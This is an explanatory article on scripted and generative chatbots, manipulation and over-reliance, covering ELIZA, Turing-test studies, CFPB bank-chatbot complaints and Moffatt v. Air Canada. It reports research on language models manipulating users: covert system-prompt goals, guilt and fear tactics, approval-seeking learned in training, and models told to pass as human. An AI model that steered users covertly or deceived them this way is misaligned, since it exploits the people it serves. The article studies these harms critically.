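# Scripted and generative dialogue systems: what they can do with a user, and the risks of manipulation and over-reliance

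## How the two kinds of system work, and what the two risks are

A dialogue system is a computer program that replies, turn after turn, to what a person types or says in ordinary language. Most people meet these programs as chatbots on the websites of banks, shops and airlines. A system's deployer is the business or public body that offers it to users and sets its aims.

In a scripted dialogue system, people write every possible reply and every path through the conversation in advance, though software may choose among them. In a generative system, a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, composes each reply during the conversation. Hybrid systems use fixed rules for some steps and a model for the rest. A language model is usually more helpful than a script to someone who wants to talk an option over or change a plan halfway. Its flexibility also gives deployers new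 ways to influence users, which creates a risk of manipulation, and gives users more reason to believe what they read, which creates a risk of over-reliance.

### Scripted systems

The simplest scripted systems use rules that pair a keyword or pattern with a reply. The program scans the user's message for the pattern and, if it finds a match, sends the reply. ELIZA, a 1966 program that people confided in, used rules like these. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a chapter of a textbook on language processing, gives a rule for an alarm clock that treats any message containing "wake me", "set an alarm" or "get me up" as a request to set the alarm. The rule would miss "I have to be out of bed by six" because the message contains none of those phrases.

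A decision tree needs to interpret little or no text. The user picks from a menu, and each choice opens another menu until the branch ends in an answer or a handover to staff, as on an automated telephone line. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes bank chatbots of both types and notes that users can typically enter only what the designers provided for.

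A more capable design goes back to GUS, a travel-planning program of 1977, and came into wide commercial use around 2010. It is built around a frame, which is in effect a form whose blanks are called slots. The slots for a flight include the origin, destination and date. The software assigns each message to a domain, such as air travel or alarm clocks, then to an intent, meaning the task the user wants done, and then extracts values for the slots. "Show me morning flights from Boston to San Francisco on Tuesday" becomes the intent to show flights, with four slots filled: origin, destination, date and time of day.

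Developers can write rules for this, but more often they label example sentences by hand and train a classifier on them. The classifier tags each word as the beginning of a slot value, the continuation of one, or neither, and assigns the sentence a domain and an intent. The program then uses a dictionary to convert "San Francisco" into an airport code. In the simplest versions, it asks a prewritten question for every empty slot, queries a database once the form is full, and inserts the result into a prewritten sentence. Some systems also compute a confidence score to decide how to respond. In the scheme Jurafsky and Martin describe, the program says "I'm sorry, I didn't understand that" if the score is low, asks "Is that correct?" if it is middling, repeats its interpretation inside the next question if it is high, and continues without confirming if it is very high.

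A system can use machine learning to interpret what users say and still send them scripted replies. In Lex V2, Amazon's service for building chatbots, even a large language model can classify intents and fill slots, but only those the developer has configured, and the replies can still be fixed in advance.

A developer's post on the company's support forum, *AWS Lex is not recognizing user intent*, shows how this can go wrong. The developer had set up an intent for policy changes with one sample sentence, "I want my husband's name removed from the policy", and a stock confirmation along the lines of "Ok we will update policy". A longer test message, which began by saying that the husband had died the month before, went to the fallback intent, even though it scored 0.78 for the right intent, above the threshold of 0.4. If the system had selected the right intent, it would have answered the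 news of the husband's death with the stock confirmation.

### Generative systems

Developers train a language model on large amounts of text to continue a text, one word piece at a time. Given everything so far, the model computes a probability for each piece in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually from among the likelier candidates, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply w₁ … wₙ in a context c is therefore a product of single steps:

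P(w₁ … wₙ | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | c, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A generative system writes each reply by continuing the text it is given, without drawing on a store of finished replies. Further training, much of it on human ratings of sample answers, makes these continuations resemble a helpful assistant's replies.

Anything specific to one conversation has to be in the context. The context normally opens with the system prompt, a set of instructions that the deployer writes and the user normally does not see, such as what the assistant is for, which tone to take, and which products to mention. The conversation so far comes next, and the software supplies it again at every turn. The software may also search the deployer's documents and paste in relevant passages. Instead of a sentence for the user, the model can produce a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to other software,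 such as a catalogue search or a refund. That software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there.

A likely continuation of a text may be false. When a model presents an invented statement as fact, this is usually called a hallucination. The CFPB attributed the problem to the underlying statistics, which are poorly suited to distinguishing correct from incorrect data. Including the right document in the context helps, but the model can still depart from it.

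One answer is to have ordinary code handle some of the steps instead of the model. In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They represented procedures for online retail, loans and telecommunications as graphs, with conditions for moving between steps. One version of their agent received the whole procedure as if-then instructions in its system prompt. In the other, code stored the graph, gave the model one step at a time with only the tools for that step, and used the results to choose the next step.

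The test covered 703 simulated scenarios. A conversation scored zero if any tool call was missing, extra or misplaced. Otherwise, its score was the share of values in the calls that were correct. GPT-4o averaged 0.564 with the long prompt and 0.717 under code control. The smaller GPT-4o-mini reached 0.649 under code control, which was higher than GPT-4o's score with the long prompt. Agents with the long prompt often continued after a tool had failed or when the customer had not given a necessary detail. Both kinds of agent sometimes copied a value from a tool's description, such as a credit score of 700 when the customer had given 720.

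These figures are a weak guide to current products because the models were from 2024, another model played the customer, and the team's company, Observe.AI, runs code-controlled agents for its clients. Still, a model cannot skip a step that code controls. Agent Script is a commercial hybrid of this type that puts fixed rules around a language model.

### One message through both

Suppose a customer of an outdoor shop types: "I need boots for a wet trip in March, but I may cancel."

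A keyword system might have a rule for "boots" and another for "cancel". Whichever stands higher in the list applies, and the customer gets either a link to the boots page or instructions for cancelling an order that does not exist. In a decision tree the customer clicks through "Footwear" and "Boots" to "Waterproof" and finds no button for the doubt about the trip. A frame-based system might extract this:

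| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Domain | Footwear |
| Intent | Find a product |
| Product | boots |
| Conditions | wet |
| Needed by | March |
| Size | (empty) |

The scripted system asks its stock question about size, searches the catalogue and reports the matches in a prewritten sentence. It has no slot for "But I may cancel", so it ignores the words, or they push the classifier towards cancelling an order, or they lower the confidence score enough that the system asks the customer to rephrase. If the shop's staff thought of the problem, they could add a slot for returns and a sentence about the returns policy, and the system could then handle the same doubt in other customers. Because staff write the sentence in advance, the system will misstate the returns period only if the writer got it wrong.

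In a generative system, the software puts the message after the shop's system prompt and a description of the available tools. The model calls the catalogue search for waterproof boots, which returns three pairs with prices. A second call fetches the returns policy, which allows 30 days for unworn boots. The system can then recommend a pair, suggest ordering in late February so that the 30 days run past the departure date, and ask which the customer might cancel, the trip or the order. If the customer says the trip has moved somewhere dry, the next reply can take that into account.

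A generative system can fail in ways a scripted one cannot. The model may skip the second call and produce a returns period of 60 days because many shops have one, and the customer may buy in January relying on that. It may also get every fact right but give biased advice. If the system prompt includes an instruction to favour the house brand, the reply may give good wet-weather reasons for the house-brand boot and leave out a better pair. The customer cannot see that instruction. A scripted system can also list the house brand first, but it cannot argue for that boot based on this customer's trip unless someone wrote the argument beforehand.

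### Steering, persuasion and manipulation

Steering is the broadest term for influence and covers any way of moving a user's choice towards an option the deployer favours. Putting a house-brand boot at the top of the list is steering, and so is making an honest argument for it. Rational persuasion is steering that works by offering reasons the user can examine and reject.

Manipulation is much harder to define. An influential account by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, defines it as hidden influence. Someone manipulates a person by intentionally and covertly influencing their decision through weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Deception is one form of manipulation, because a planted false belief can influence someone without their noticing, but appeals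 to mood or to mental shortcuts also count. On this account, a nutrition label is a fair nudge, while placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, though perhaps still justified. Coercion doesn't count as manipulation because a threat is open.

The standard objection is that people often manipulate others openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, gives the examples of nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips. The target usually knows what is happening, and most people would still call it manipulation. Susser and colleagues reply that an open guilt trip is probably a covert one that failed, but that seems strained for a teenager who nags for a phone. Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery or as pressure short of coercion, and some accept either. Joel Rudinow, for example, defined it in 1978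 in terms of deception or playing on a supposed weakness.

The most useful definition of manipulation for chatbots is steering a user by hiding the aim or by exploiting a weakness, instead of giving the user reasons to weigh. Because either method is enough, the definition covers both the concealed instruction to favor the house brand and a bot that makes a customer feel guilty for leaving without hiding anything.

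*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) breaks manipulation into incentive, covertness, harm and intent. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Harm depends on whether they would have been better off without the influence, which is often disputed. Accounts of manipulation disagree about intent.

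Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional. A language model has no intentions in the everyday sense, and its developers may never have wanted it to manipulate anyone. Carroll and colleagues explain that it can still learn to manipulate, either by imitating manipulative passages in its training text or because the training rewards human approval, and raters may prefer an authoritative answer to a correct one. They propose a functional test, under which a system has intent if its behaviour can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They admit that nobody agrees on how to measure this. But dropping intent altogether would count accidents as manipulation, such as a harmful message that a system sent once while trying out options at random.

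A third position does not require intent to manipulate. Michael Klenk, in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation is careless influence, in which the influencer pursues an effect without caring whether the method gives the target any reason to go along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to an algorithm that tries out many interface designs and keeps whichever sells most. Nobody chose the manipulative design, but one could trace the manipulation to a designer who took too little care to prevent it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) goes further and allows intent to be inferred from the designers' aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects.

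Research at Google DeepMind makes the dispute somewhat more concrete. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) report nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, investments and food supplements. Some participants talked with Gemini 3 Pro under a system prompt that gave it a covert goal and told it to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked with it under a prompt that gave it only the covert goal and told it not to deceive. A control group read cards that argued for one side.

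In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model was prompted to use one, and 8.8% did when it was not, so a deployer can get some manipulation without requesting it. It is uncertain how much of the 8.8% comes from the covert goal, because no group talked with a model that had no goal to promote, and another language model counted the manipulative replies.

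Conversations with more tactics were not reliably more influential, either, so counting tactics such as guilt trips is a poor way to estimate how much a chatbot influences people. On public policy, both kinds of conversation shifted beliefs more than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. On investments, the openly instructed model was better at strengthening a view people already held, but no better at reversing one.

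The carelessness view best fits sales chatbots. A shop that gives a model a sales target and never checks how the model meets it has made a choice, even if no one at the shop wrote or wanted the sentence that swayed the customer. The shop's intent still affects how much blame it deserves.

### Over-reliance

Over-reliance, unlike manipulation, is something the user does. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe it as accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or handing over a decision that one should have kept. It differs from trust because it is an act rather than an attitude. Someone short of time may rely on a system they distrust. The opposite error, ignoring good advice because it comes from a machine, also has bad consequences. Dependence is a longer-term habit of using the system in place of one's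 own judgement.

Generative systems encourage over-reliance through their style. They state errors in the same fluent, assured prose as facts, sometimes with citations, and they tend to agree with what the user already believes. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief containing six invented cases, even though checking sources is part of a lawyer's job. A customer may be infuriated by a scripted menu that loops back to the start, but is unlikely to believe that it has understood the problem.

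Definitions of over-reliance based on wrong output miss a case that arises in selling. Every statement about the house-brand boot may be accurate, but a customer who takes the recommendation as neutral has still relied on it too much. Over-reliance on a commercial system therefore means acting on its output more than is warranted by its accuracy or by how well it serves the user's interests. This can happen without manipulation, since the customer who believed in the 60-day returns period was misled by a plain error. But a customer who has stopped checking is also easier to manipulate.

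### Four questions to ask of any system

A person chose each reply in a scripted system and can answer for it. When a model generates a reply, neither the developer who trained the model nor the deployer who wrote the system prompt has seen that reply.

An auditor with enough time can read a whole script before the system is used, so a regulator can find the offending line. With a generative system, the auditor can only read the prompt and sample some conversations. A script that can be inspected may still be manipulative. Carroll and colleagues note that people create most deceptive web designs, such as subscriptions that are much easier to start than to cancel.

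A scripted system adapts to the user only along branches that its designers planned. A language model can tailor its explanation to a customer's plans for a wet trip in March, and the same ability would let it tailor a sales pitch to that customer's worries.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) distinguishes a system's stated aim, such as to help or inform, from a hidden one, such as to upsell or to keep the user from leaving. In a scripted system, the hidden aim often shows in the menus, for instance when there is no cancel button. In a generative system, it may be in a system prompt that users never see, or it may come from training, in which case the deployer may not know about it either. Disclosure (telling users that they are talking to a machine or that a recommendation is paid for) can address only aims that the deployer knows about and is willing to state.

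## ELIZA: a script that people confided in

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote the program ELIZA in the mid-1960s to hold typed conversations in English. It replied by looking up words in a short list and rearranging the user's sentences. Some people confided in it anyway, and the tendency to credit a simple program with understanding or feeling is now called the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum published the rules in full, so anyone can check how simple they were.

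### How the program built a reply

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that applied rules from a separate file, called a script. Changing the script changed the conversation, and there were scripts in Welsh and German. The famous one, DOCTOR, imitates a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns a patient's statements back into questions. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can plausibly act as if they know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking.

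A script consists mainly of keywords, which can have ranks. If a sentence contains several keywords, the program starts with the highest-ranking one. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranks "I" because Weizenbaum thought that people who talk about everybody usually have someone specific in mind. The program therefore replies with a question about who that is. In DOCTOR, "computer", "machine" and their plurals have the highest rank, 50, and trigger replies such as "Do computers worry you".

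Each keyword has one or more decomposition patterns, which split the sentence into numbered parts. In Weizenbaum's notation, 0 stands for any number of words, so the pattern (0 YOU 0 ME) splits "It seems that you hate me" into "it seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". Each pattern has its own reassembly templates. The template WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU uses only the third part and gives "What makes you think I hate you". The program tries the patterns in order, so a script writer puts the specific ones first and a catch-all last. Each time a pattern matches, the program uses that pattern's next template, and it returns to the first after using them all. This makes the small stock of replies less obvious.

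The program also swaps pronouns as it reads. "My" becomes "your", "I" and "me" become "you", and "you" becomes "I". The swap ignores grammar, so "You are very helpful" becomes "I are very helpful", and the template has to supply the correct "I am".

### One sentence through DOCTOR

In the sample conversation that Weizenbaum printed, the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." The published script handles it as follows:

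1. The program reads from the left. "Well" is not a keyword, so when the program reaches the comma without having found one, it deletes everything up to that point.
2. "My" is a keyword of rank 2, and the program changes it to "your". It changes "me" to "you", but "me" has no patterns of its own and does not count as a keyword. None of the other words is a keyword either. The text is now "your boyfriend made you come here".
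3. The first pattern under "my" is (0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0), which requires a word with a family tag somewhere after "your". The script gives that tag to words such as "mother", "brother" and "wife", but not to "boyfriend", so the pattern fails.
4. The next pattern, (0 YOUR 0), fits any sentence containing "your". Its third part is "boyfriend made you come here".
5. The first template for that pattern is YOUR 3, and the program prints "Your boyfriend made you come here".

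Because "my" was the top keyword, the program also put the third part into one of four memory templates and stored the result in a queue. Much later in the conversation, the user typed only "Bullies", which contains no keyword. The program usually responds to such a message with one of four stock remarks, such as "Please go on", but when an internal counter is in the right state, it prints the oldest item in the queue instead. Here it asked whether the bullies had anything to do with the boyfriend making the user come there.

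Under the published rules, ELIZA brought up the boyfriend only because the user's sentence about him was first in a queue that also held four later sentences about her parents. The reply looks like a therapist's insight, but any connection between the boyfriend and bullies came from the user. Weizenbaum made the same point about the whole conversation: speakers assume their partner has background knowledge and can reason, and so supply most of the apparent understanding themselves.

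Apart from the queue, ELIZA discarded everything the user typed, so it could not draw a conclusion from two statements. Weizenbaum acknowledged that one of ELIZA's main objectives had been to conceal its lack of understanding, and he thought a useful successor would have to reveal when it did not understand. Later slot-filling systems do this when they report that they did not understand the user.

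### What the recovered code corrects

Most people who have tried ELIZA have used a version written by someone else. Weizenbaum published the DOCTOR script but not the program's code. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay et al., 2025) describes how the programmer Bernie Cosell wrote a Lisp version from the published description. His version spread over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 a hobby magazine printed a short BASIC version, which reached owners of early home computers. Weizenbaum wrote the original in MAD-SLIP, which combined the programming language MAD with his own tools for handling lists. For about fifty years, though, many people believed he had used Lisp, partly because the printed script had Lisp-like brackets.

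In 2021 Jeff Shrager, who wrote the BASIC version, and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of the original code among Weizenbaum's papers. The team transcribed it, wrote a few missing functions, and got it running on an emulated IBM 7094 in December 2024. When they gave it the 1966 script and the user's lines from the 1966 conversation, it reproduced the published replies except in two places, where this version lacked a feature Weizenbaum had described.

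The rerun makes it much less likely that Weizenbaum polished ELIZA's lines in the famous dialogue, although the archive does contain other conversations that he edited by hand. We can't learn from the rerun who typed the other lines, or how many worse conversations he left out.

The recovered program fails easily. It crashes on "you are 999 today", and in a demonstration by Lane and colleagues it answered "your spoon is too big" with "What about your own spoon is too big".

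ELIZA also had a teaching mode, which Weizenbaum barely mentioned in print. A user who typed a plus sign could add rules, replace templates, change a keyword's rank and save the result. The teaching mode explains the program's name, since Eliza Doolittle takes speech lessons in Shaw's *Pygmalion*. But a person had to type in each new rule, because the program did not learn from conversation.

Historians also question whether Weizenbaum set out to build a chatbot. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that he wanted instead to study how people come to mistake such a program for an intelligent one. Weizenbaum's 1966 paper gives this some support. He proposed experiments in which subjects would believe that a person was typing in another room, while the experimenter made the script steadily worse to find out when the belief broke down.

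### What Weizenbaum saw, and what he concluded

In 1966, Weizenbaum wrote that some subjects had been very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He warned that it was dangerous how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding. He did not say how many subjects there were or how he had questioned them.

Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was a program. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. The story is best known from his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) and does not appear in his 1966 paper on ELIZA.

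The book describes the incident with the secretary and a separate one about privacy. In the second, Weizenbaum suggested saving everyone's conversations so that he could examine them, and people accused him of wanting to spy on their intimate thoughts. A common retelling combines the two, with the secretary outraged to learn that he can read the logs of her conversations.

The incidents suggest that people typed things to ELIZA that they would not have wanted a colleague to see. They do not support Weizenbaum's stronger conclusion that even brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". People want privacy when they write a diary, without supposing that the diary understands them, and the complaint about the logs was about Weizenbaum reading them. The secretary typed such things knowing that ELIZA was a program, so a notice saying "You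 are talking to a machine" would have told her nothing new.

It also troubled Weizenbaum that some psychiatrists thought DOCTOR could grow into a nearly automatic form of therapy. He replied in the book that computers ought not to do certain things, even if they become able to. He argued that computers calculate, whereas important decisions about people call for judgement, which depends on compassion and wisdom that a machine lacks.

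This is a moral objection, so making the program more capable would not answer it. It also does not depend on the claim that machines cannot understand. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) had argued that no person or machine understands absolutely, and that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation. Someone who judges therapy by its results could accept all this and still ask whether patients got better. Weizenbaum's anecdotes cannot settle that question, and trial evidence came only with later scripted therapy programs such as Woebot.

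### ELIZA beside language models

Weizenbaum called his users' confusion a striking form of Turing's test. In the standard version, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time and must decide which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test on ELIZA and three language models. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, added a longer version.

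The five-minute experiments involved 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each participant played four rounds as judge and four as the human the judge had to identify, which produced 1,023 games. In the longer experiment, 205 online participants played 396 fifteen-minute games. ELIZA was a modern Python program based on the DOCTOR script, and all the machines paused before replying, as a person typing would.

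All the language models were told to convince the judge that they were human. Some were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows the share of games in which the judge picked the machine over the real person. Random guessing would give 50%.

| System | Persona | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% | not tested |
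| GPT-5 | yes | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | yes | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | no | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | none | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% | not tested |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than the actual human when it had been given the persona, but without the persona it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants. Fluent text alone was therefore not enough to pass for a person. Most of the difference came from a few lines of instruction that the judges never saw, which in a commercial system are written by the deployer.

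Some of the choices behind ELIZA's 23% were probably guesses, since judges had to choose someone. Others came from people who thought ELIZA was too unpleasant to be an AI. One judge found it sarcastic, and another doubted that an AI would be so rude. Unlike Weizenbaum's users, who took its replies for understanding, these judges noticed that it did not behave like ChatGPT. Something similar may have happened in the pair's earlier *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), where judges talked to one partner at a time. ELIZA scored 22% in that study, ahead of the best version of GPT-3.5 at 20%.

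It is not clear whether more time helps judges detect a script. Among online participants, ELIZA's success rate fell from 27% in the five-minute games to 17% in the fifteen-minute ones. But within the five-minute experiments, judges did slightly worse against it in games that lasted longer. Familiarity with chatbots did not reliably help judges spot any of the machines.

The result for language models is not confined to English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish, without ELIZA, in which the judges' final answers were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. With so few games, the test could have missed a moderate ability to tell language models from humans.

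These experiments measure whether people mistake a program for a person, not whether they confide in it or act on its advice. The secretary wanted to talk to ELIZA privately even though she knew it was a program. ELIZA's low score is therefore consistent with what Weizenbaum saw, and we cannot conclude from GPT-4.5's high score that people would trust its recommendations.

### Trust without an aim behind it

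ELIZA is good evidence that people can place too much trust in a system with almost no abilities. It is poor evidence about manipulation. Weizenbaum designed the program to hide its lack of understanding, which is a kind of deception, but he did not design it to sell anything or steer users towards a particular choice.

In ELIZA's teaching mode, someone could have used a single command to add a template recommending a paid course to anyone who typed "unhappy". The program would then have printed the recommendation whenever that template's turn came, even to a user who had just refused it. It could not have asked why the user refused, remembered the answer or tried another argument.

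Bergen, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, points out that many people would like to use bots to get others to reveal their social security numbers, vote for a party or buy a product. A script like DOCTOR could make such a request, but a language model can also respond to the user's objections and keep working towards the same goal for the rest of the conversation.

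## Customer service chatbots at US banks and Air Canada

Businesses later used keyword rules and decision trees much like ELIZA's in customer service, where a useless or false reply can cost the user money. In June 2023 the CFPB published a study of how US banks used chatbots and what their customers complained about. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer its chatbot had misinformed.

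### What bank customers complained about

By 2023 the ten largest US commercial banks all had chatbots. The CFPB cited an estimate that over 98 million people, or 37% of the US population, had used one in 2022. The 37% probably refers to adults, since 98 million is only about 30% of the whole population. Bank of America's chatbot, Erica, had served nearly 32 million customers by October 2022.

Much of the industry used simple scripted chatbots, but some banks used more advanced ones. Capital One, for instance, trained its chatbot Eno on real customer conversations. Chatbots appealed to banks mainly because they saved money, and the CFPB repeated a 2017 market research forecast's figure of about $0.70 saved per conversation.

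The bureau quoted eight complaints from 2020 to early 2023. One person received a collection notice for a debt they said they did not owe. The collector's online chat kept repeating the same questions and telling them to log in, but they had no account. Another customer, who had a card payment due that day, got stuck in a loop with the virtual assistant and expected a late fee. The CFPB calls these exchanges "doom loops".

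Other complaints were about disputes. One customer was told in a chat that the bank would open a dispute and credit their account within 48 hours. The following week there was no trace of the dispute. The customer was promised the same thing in a second chat, and wrote the complaint during a third. They referred to an "agent", so they may have been chatting with a person working from a script. The CFPB regards staff who must follow rigid scripts as much the same problem as chatbots.

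The bureau had less evidence of chatbots giving wrong information. It relied mostly on studies of general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and did not test the banks' own chatbots. The complaints also can't show how often any of these failures happened, because customers who quickly get what they need from a chatbot have no reason to write to a regulator. The bureau withheld the companies' names, so readers can't check which chatbots were scripted.

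### Why a script leads to dead ends

The debt collector's loop is easy to reproduce with a few rules. Suppose the script's writers assumed that anyone asking about a debt has an account, so every branch about debts starts with an account lookup. If the lookup fails, a rule sends the user to the login page. A user who returns to the chat without logging in gets the same replies, because the script starts again from the top. An employee would probably realise by the second attempt that the user was not a customer.

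The script's writers could prevent this loop by adding a rule that transfers the user to staff after two failed attempts. The script causes the loop, and it lacks this rule because of a decision about staffing.

Disputes can fail because a keyword system starts the dispute procedure only if the customer uses one of the expected words, and "I never bought this" may contain none of them. Banks must by law handle disputes, so a bank can break the law if its system misses one. Even a chatbot that recognises a dispute may only be able to read out the record that the customer says is wrong. In one of the complaints, an automated system kept confirming that a person's credit report was unfrozen, but their mortgage company could not obtain it for two weeks.

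A bank can also save money when its chatbot leaves customers at a dead end, since a customer may give up on a disputed charge after three loops without being given any reason to drop it. The CFPB suggested that some companies may choose automation partly because it is less likely to waive a fee, although the article it cited was about software that sets rents. Competition does little to correct this, because people discover how bad the service is only after they have signed up, and borrowers usually cannot choose their mortgage servicer. If a bank knows that its chatbot wears people down and doesn't fix it, this starts to look like manipulation, but the complaints contain no evidence of what the banks knew.

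### The bureau's position in 2026

In its press release on the study, the CFPB advised banks not to make a chatbot their main service channel when it clearly could not meet customers' needs. The advice had no legal force, and ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported that the study imposed no obligations and that the bureau proposed no new rules with it. PYMNTS's *Regulatory Backlash Against Chatbots Comes as Banks Find Value in Their Use* describes a 2024 White House announcement that the bureau would identify when banks' use of chatbots is unlawful.

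In May 2025, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, which are listed in the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The list does not include the chatbot study, but it does include a data security circular that the study cited. In the same notice, the bureau committed to issuing new guidance only if it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and to enforcing only where statute requires it. The law firm Covington's *Funding Haze and Deregulatory Pursuits* (2026) describes steps towards resuming supervision and enforcement, though under very different conditions.

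The 2023 study is still on the bureau's website, but the press release and a CFPB blog post about bank chatbots' failures are now marked as archived and possibly outdated. The statutes behind the study still bind banks, whether a person or a chatbot answers the customer, but the bureau shows little interest in applying them to chatbots.

The bureau has also made this kind of evidence harder to collect. In 2023 it encouraged people who could not get past a chatbot to file a complaint. Since February 2026 its complaint form has opened with warning notices that the Consumer Federation of America's *CFPB Takes Steps to Reduce the Number of People Who Seek Help* (2026) calls aggressive. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the bureau attributed the changes to a large volume of complaints from credit repair firms and social media influencers. The bureau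 received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million the year before.

In August 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) announced that it would stop publishing complainants' own accounts because they were one-sided, according to Berry's *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* (2026). The accounts are one-sided, but the 2023 study drew its examples from them, and outside researchers will not be able to do this with new complaints.

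From 1 January 2027, a California law will require businesses with revenue above $500 million to put a customer through to a person, or schedule a return call, within 15 minutes. Each violation can cost the business up to $5,000. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) also reports that Zendesk, which sells customer service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. A business therefore avoids paying for both the software's failed attempt and the employee who takes over.

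### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because a close relative has died. These facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

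The chatbot replied that someone who needed to travel immediately, or who had already travelled, could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". But the words "bereavement fares" in the same reply linked to a page where Air Canada said it did not consider requests made after the journey.

Moffatt also phoned the airline that day and learned that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (amounts in Canadian dollars). There is no evidence that the employee mentioned claiming the discount afterwards. Moffatt paid $794.98 for the flight out and, five days later, $845.38 for the flight home. They applied for the discount on 17 November, then spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 they sent a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. An employee admitted that it contained "misleading words", pointed to the link,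 and wrote that Air Canada had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still could not agree on a refund.

Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

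Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote for the tribunal that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. That wording is the tribunal's paraphrase, although news reports often present it as the airline's own argument. Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was just one part of Air Canada's website, and the company was responsible for everything on it.

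The airline's better argument was that the correct rule was on a page one click away. Rivers answered that Air Canada had not explained why a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no way of knowing which part was right. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price, because they had looked into the discount first and pursued the refund diligently afterwards.

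The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement rate. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The decision contains two addition errors of $10 each, both to Moffatt's disadvantage. The fares and charges it lists give damages of $670.88.

In hindsight, Moffatt relied too much on a false reply, but the tribunal judged that reliance by what a customer could have known at the time. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put more of the burden on users in Senate testimony that the CFPB quoted in its study. He said that users are responsible for verifying what language models tell them, but worried that they would do so less as the models improved. The tribunal's approach seems fairer for questions about a company's own policy, because Air Canada could have checked one stored or generated answer against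 its rules with far less effort than thousands of customers could.

### Was Air Canada's chatbot scripted?

Air Canada's chatbot was probably scripted. The tribunal did not decide the question, because Air Canada gave it no information about how the chatbot worked. The law firm McMillan pointed out in *A Word of Caution* that it may have been a rule-based system sending prewritten replies. The best evidence is in *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an article in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, which quotes an Air Canada spokesperson as saying that the chatbot was "developed before generative AI capabilities … became available". Moffatt used it about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

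That statement comes from the company that lost the case, and nobody has published the chatbot's code or stored replies. It is also unknown how the false sentence got there. A writer may have misread the policy, or the policy may have changed after someone wrote the reply. Still, the available evidence suggests that the sentence was not an AI hallucination, though many accounts treat the case as a famous example of one.

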